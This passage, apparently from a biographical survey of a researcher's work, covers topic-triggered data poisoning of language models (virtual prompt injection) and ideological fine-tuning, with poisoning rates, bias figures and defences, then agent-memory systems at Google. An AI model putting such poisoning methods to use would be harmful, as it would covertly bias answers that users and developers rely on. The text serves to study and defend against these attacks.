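The number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies by attack. A few dozen were enough to bias answers about Biden, while poisoning the agents in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments took hundreds. It also depends on what the clean data contains. In another VPI experiment, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the team added clean examples about Biden equal to 1% of the data, and the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13.0%. Clean examples on the same topic can counteract the poisoned ones, even if a large amount of unrelated data does not. But a developer cannot supply balanced examples on every topic an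 attacker might choose.

### How later researchers have used and criticised VPI

Surveys treat VPI as a standard example of an attack on instruction tuning. Zhou and colleagues include it in their review of backdoor threats, and *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) cites it as a reason to secure the whole process of collecting training data.

The most detailed re-examination of VPI is *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues at the University of Waterloo. They reused the VPI data on Biden, OpenAI and abortion to attack Llama 2, a newer model than the original LLaMA, and called VPI the state of the art among attacks triggered by meaning. On a negativity scale from 0 to 1, negative steering raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.37 in one version of the attack and 0.48 in another. Positive steering lowered it only to 0.11, because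 the clean model was already fairly positive. The original experiments also had limited room for positive steering on Biden and OpenAI.

VPI outperformed the other attacks that Das and colleagues tested, but they say part of its lead may come from better-written training data rather than the method. VPI's training responses came from GPT-4, while the other attacks used responses from Llama 2, a weaker model.

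They also criticise earlier research, including VPI, for focusing on outsiders who can poison only a little data. A company that wants to influence public opinion could build the bias into its own model and poison as much data as it likes. Yan and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in their footnote but had not tested it. The two defences in the Waterloo study could reduce the bias, but either made the model noticeably less capable or required a lot of extra computation.

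Data filters have had mixed results against other attacks that use a topic as the trigger. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested tools that look for unusual text on a dataset with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of these tools found none of the poisoned examples, and the best reached an F1 score of only 0.378. The VPI filter used a better criterion, since it checked whether each response suited its instruction. The two studies used different attacks, though, so their results are not directly comparable.

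Filtering is also impossible for someone who has only the finished model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, from 1B to 70B parameters, to test whether a defender could find the triggers without seeing the training data. One type of backdoor resembles VPI, in which the model becomes negative whenever a request concerns a particular famous person. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. The most successful one tried thousands of possible triggers, but the researchers had included the correct one in the list, whereas a real defender would have to think of the right topic first.

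## Security studies after Samsung and the move to Google, 2024 to 2026

The VPI experiments changed a model's answers on one topic and left its other answers almost unchanged. While still at the University of Southern California, however, Yan joined a study in which political bias spread from one topic to others. Yan also contributed to a defence for users who can't access a model's internals, and led a study of backdoor detectors. Yan finished the PhD in 2024, and Yan's research at Google has mostly been on agents and their memory.

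### Political bias that spreads between topics

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily partisan instruction-tuning data shifts a model's politics. Yan was the third of five authors. The team built a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics, starting from Pew Research survey questions. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions and gave each one a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

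The team then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 examples from one topic, all with the same leaning. They removed training questions that also touched on any of the other five topics, so that a change there would show the bias spreading. GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, and the bias score is the difference between two shares:

$$S = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left})$$

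The table shows scores after training on right-leaning answers about race, calculated from the answer shares in the paper. A score of −1 means every answer leans left, and 1 means every answer leans right.

| Topic of the test questions | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, after training | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.83 | 0.51 | −0.82 | 0.69 |
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.83 |
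| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | 0.68 | −0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | 0.12 | −0.85 | 0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| Science | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.52 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5 ended up further to the right on guns and the economy than on race, the only topic it had trained on. The paper also describes the model's answers on science as strongly right-leaning, which is an overstatement because about 41% leaned right and 53% were neutral. Before the training, 57% had leaned left.

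Llama 2 changed less than GPT-3.5, and in one case it shifted in the opposite direction from its training data. After it was trained on right-leaning answers about immigration, its share of right-leaning answers about guns fell from 46% to 27%. The same data moved GPT-3.5 to the right on guns.

Small amounts of data were often enough to spread the bias to other topics. With 100 left-leaning examples about gender, Llama 2's scores on race and the economy came close to −1, and its score on immigration fell from about zero to −0.7. A hundred right-leaning examples moved race and the economy clearly to the right but had almost no effect on immigration. The bias still spread when the team mixed 1,000 partisan examples into the whole Alpaca dataset, where they made up about one in fifty examples.

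Chen and colleagues tested whether the models had changed their positions or only picked up partisan phrases that GPT-4 recognises. They gave the models the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a public test written by people, and had another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89 points on the same scale, depending on the training topic. Llama 2 moved by only 0.03 to 0.34 points, with the smallest shift coming from the data on race. The evidence for a general turn to the right is therefore much stronger for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2.

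VPI had a much narrower effect, and even steering a model against OpenAI changed its answers about DeepMind only slightly. The ordinary training data mixed with the poisoned examples cannot fully explain this difference, because the political bias also spread when partisan examples made up just 2% of the data. The content of the examples probably matters more. Right-leaning opinions on race and on taxes often appear together in the text that models learn from, while criticism of OpenAI is not so closely linked to other opinions. Neither study tested this explanation, and they measured different things. The template for collecting political answers also asked the model to take a distinct ideological position, so the scores may exaggerate how partisan its everyday answers would be.

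Because this manipulation spreads across topics and, unlike VPI, has no trigger, a developer who checks a model's politics on almost any topic has a chance of noticing it.

The study covered only American politics, and the researchers fine-tuned only two models in the main experiments. Unlike the *BITE* team, which had released its data, they published the political questions but withheld the partisan answers so that nobody could use the answers to bias a model.

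### Defending a model from the outside

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence for this situation in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*. Yan was the fifth of eight authors, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2025.

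The developer keeps a pool of correctly labelled examples and adds a few to each query. If the task is to classify film reviews, the model receives several correctly labelled reviews before the user's review. Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, and here the examples lead the model to rely more on the review's content and less on the trigger. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether the model has a backdoor.

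The team tried random examples, examples similar to the query, and random examples to which ChatGPT had added a short explanation of each label. The examples with explanations usually worked best. Similar examples often did worse than random ones.

They tested the defence on Llama 2 7B after poisoning 10% of its fine-tuning data, using three of the four datasets from *BITE*. The table compares the attack success rates, in percent, of explained examples and back-translation, an existing defence that translates each query into Chinese and back to try to remove the trigger. It covers film reviews and questions sorted by type.

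| Trigger | Reviews, no defence | Reviews, back-translation | Reviews, explained examples | Questions, no defence | Questions, back-translation | Questions, explained examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.1 | 29.0 | 10.3 | 99.2 | 48.3 | 12.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 | 0.2 |
| Biblical style | 69.1 | 31.4 | 27.6 | 52.3 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| Uncommon grammar | 100.0 | 33.8 | 40.5 | 100.0 | 7.7 | 0.2 |

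On the questions, the defence almost eliminated three of the four attacks. It was less reliable on the reviews, where back-translation did slightly better against two attacks and the fixed-sentence attack still worked more than half the time. This may be because the team added five examples per label, which gave 30 for the six types of question but only 10 for the two kinds of review.

The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean reviews, but it lowered it by 5 to 9 percentage points on the tweets and questions. It also makes every query longer and more expensive, and the developer has to know the task in advance to choose suitable examples.

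For cases where the task is unknown, Mo and colleagues asked a newer model, Llama 3 8B, to check its own first answer. On film reviews, this cut the success rates of five attacks from at least 95% to between 1% and 38%. Earlier, asking Alpaca for unbiased answers had done little against VPI. The two tests used different models and tasks. A model can check its label for a film review because there is usually one correct label, but an answer about a politician has no single correct tone.

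In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025), Yan, Mo, Ren and Robin Jia found that backdoor detectors with good benchmark scores were not necessarily reliable across models trained in different ways.

### The post at Google

By March 2025, papers listed Yan's affiliation as Google Cloud AI Research. On 28 March 2026, Yan's home page listed Yan as a Senior Research Scientist working to improve the "agentic capabilities and trustworthiness" of large language models. Most of the Google papers on that page are about agentic capabilities. A Google Research post of 21 April 2026 describes Yan and Chen-Yu Lee, a regular co-author, as research scientists at Google Cloud.

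### Remembering earlier conversations

A language model does not by itself retain information about a user between conversations. A health assistant, for example, may need to recall an allergy the user mentioned weeks ago. Developers can store old conversations and search them, but they often cut the text at fixed points, which can split one subject across several entries. The search method also usually stays the same regardless of how well it works.

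*In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with a system called Reflective Memory Management. Yan was the second of 15 authors. When a conversation ends, a language model divides it by topic and summarizes each part. The model then compares each summary with similar ones already in memory and either adds it as a new entry or merges it with an old one.

When the user asks something new, a search program, the retriever, fetches 20 entries and a smaller component, the reranker, chooses five of them. The retriever represents the request as a vector $q$ and each entry as a vector $m_i$. The reranker adjusts both and scores how well they match:

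$$s_i = (q + W_q q)^\top (m_i + W_m m_i)$$

$W_q$ and $W_m$ are matrices of numbers that change as the system learns. The reranker adds some random noise to the scores, so entries with lower scores occasionally get a chance. The language model then answers the user and cites the entries it used. Each cited entry earns a reward $R$ of 1 and each uncited entry earns −1. The reranker's numbers, together called $\phi$, then change by

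$$\Delta\phi = \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\phi \log P$$

where $P$ is the probability of the selection the reranker made, $\eta$ sets the size of the change and $b$ is a constant. The update makes useful selections more likely in future, and nobody has to label any data by hand.

On LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations, Reflective Memory Management answered 70.4% correctly, compared with 57.4% for a model given as much of the conversation history as would fit. Ordinary search with the same retriever reached 63.6%, so about half of the 13-point gain came from searching the history at all. With a weaker retriever, Reflective Memory Management scored 61.2%, only 2.4 points above ordinary search. The model answered 90.2% correctly when given exactly the right passages, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

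Accuracy fell to 31.0% when the team applied the rewards directly to the retriever instead of using a separate reranker. They attribute the drop to having too little data to retrain such a large component. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger language model, scored 58.6%, below the 61.2% of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, possibly because Pro declined more questions about personal information. Tan and colleagues warn that stored conversations may contain sensitive details and recommend encryption and asking for users' consent.

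### Learning from earlier tasks

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to agents, which tend to repeat their mistakes because they start each task afresh. The paper listed Yan second of 17 authors and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

After each task, a language model uses the record of the agent's actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. It then writes a few general lessons, which are strategies if the agent succeeded and warnings if it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. Before the next task, the system finds the lessons from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions, without changing the underlying model.

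In an interview with VentureBeat, Yan gave the example of an agent that fails to find a pair of Sony headphones because its search returns more than 4,000 products. The agent would learn to write a better search query and filter by category, so that, in Yan's words, it "doesn't start from scratch with each customer".

The main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. One of the two earlier memory systems stored complete records of past tasks, and the other stored routines taken from successful ones.

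| Model | No memory | Better of two earlier memory systems | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank with five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

In the last column, the agent attempts each task five times, and the system compares these attempts so that it can write better lessons. The score is for one attempt chosen at random, so the improvement does not come from picking the best of five. This method requires much more computing.

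ReasoningBank also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software. Mind2Web, another web test, counts a task as complete only if every step is right. The gain there was tiny in absolute terms, with Gemini 2.5 Flash going from 1.0% to 1.6% on types of website that were new to the agent. All these models date from 2025, so the gains are more informative than the scores.

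Learning from failures as well as successes raised the share of shopping tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed from 46.5% to 49.7%. But adding failures to the system that stores routines lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

The language model that judges success was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% and found similar results across that range. But the simulated errors were random, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who deliberately gives an agent misleading experiences. Yan and Lee (2026) write in a Google Research post, also called *ReasoningBank*, that the system simply adds new lessons to the old ones, and they leave better ways of combining them to future work.

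Yan told VentureBeat that in one case the memory saved "almost twice the operational costs" because the agent avoided eight steps of trial and error. The average saving was smaller, with agents using ReasoningBank needing between 9% and 16% fewer steps on WebArena than agents without memory. Judging the attempts and writing the lessons also takes extra computing. The interview does not cover AI safety or security, and Yan's home page lists no talks on either.

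### Other work at Google

Yan's other papers at Google are mainly about training models. *Magnet* (2025; Yan was fourth of 12 authors) generates practice conversations that teach models to use tools over several turns. *SAGE* (2026; sixth of ten) generates difficult questions for training agents that search through many documents. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026; third of ten) uses expert solutions to teach models to reason step by step. Yan's home page also lists the 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, credited to the Gemini team as a whole, but does not specify Yan's part in it.
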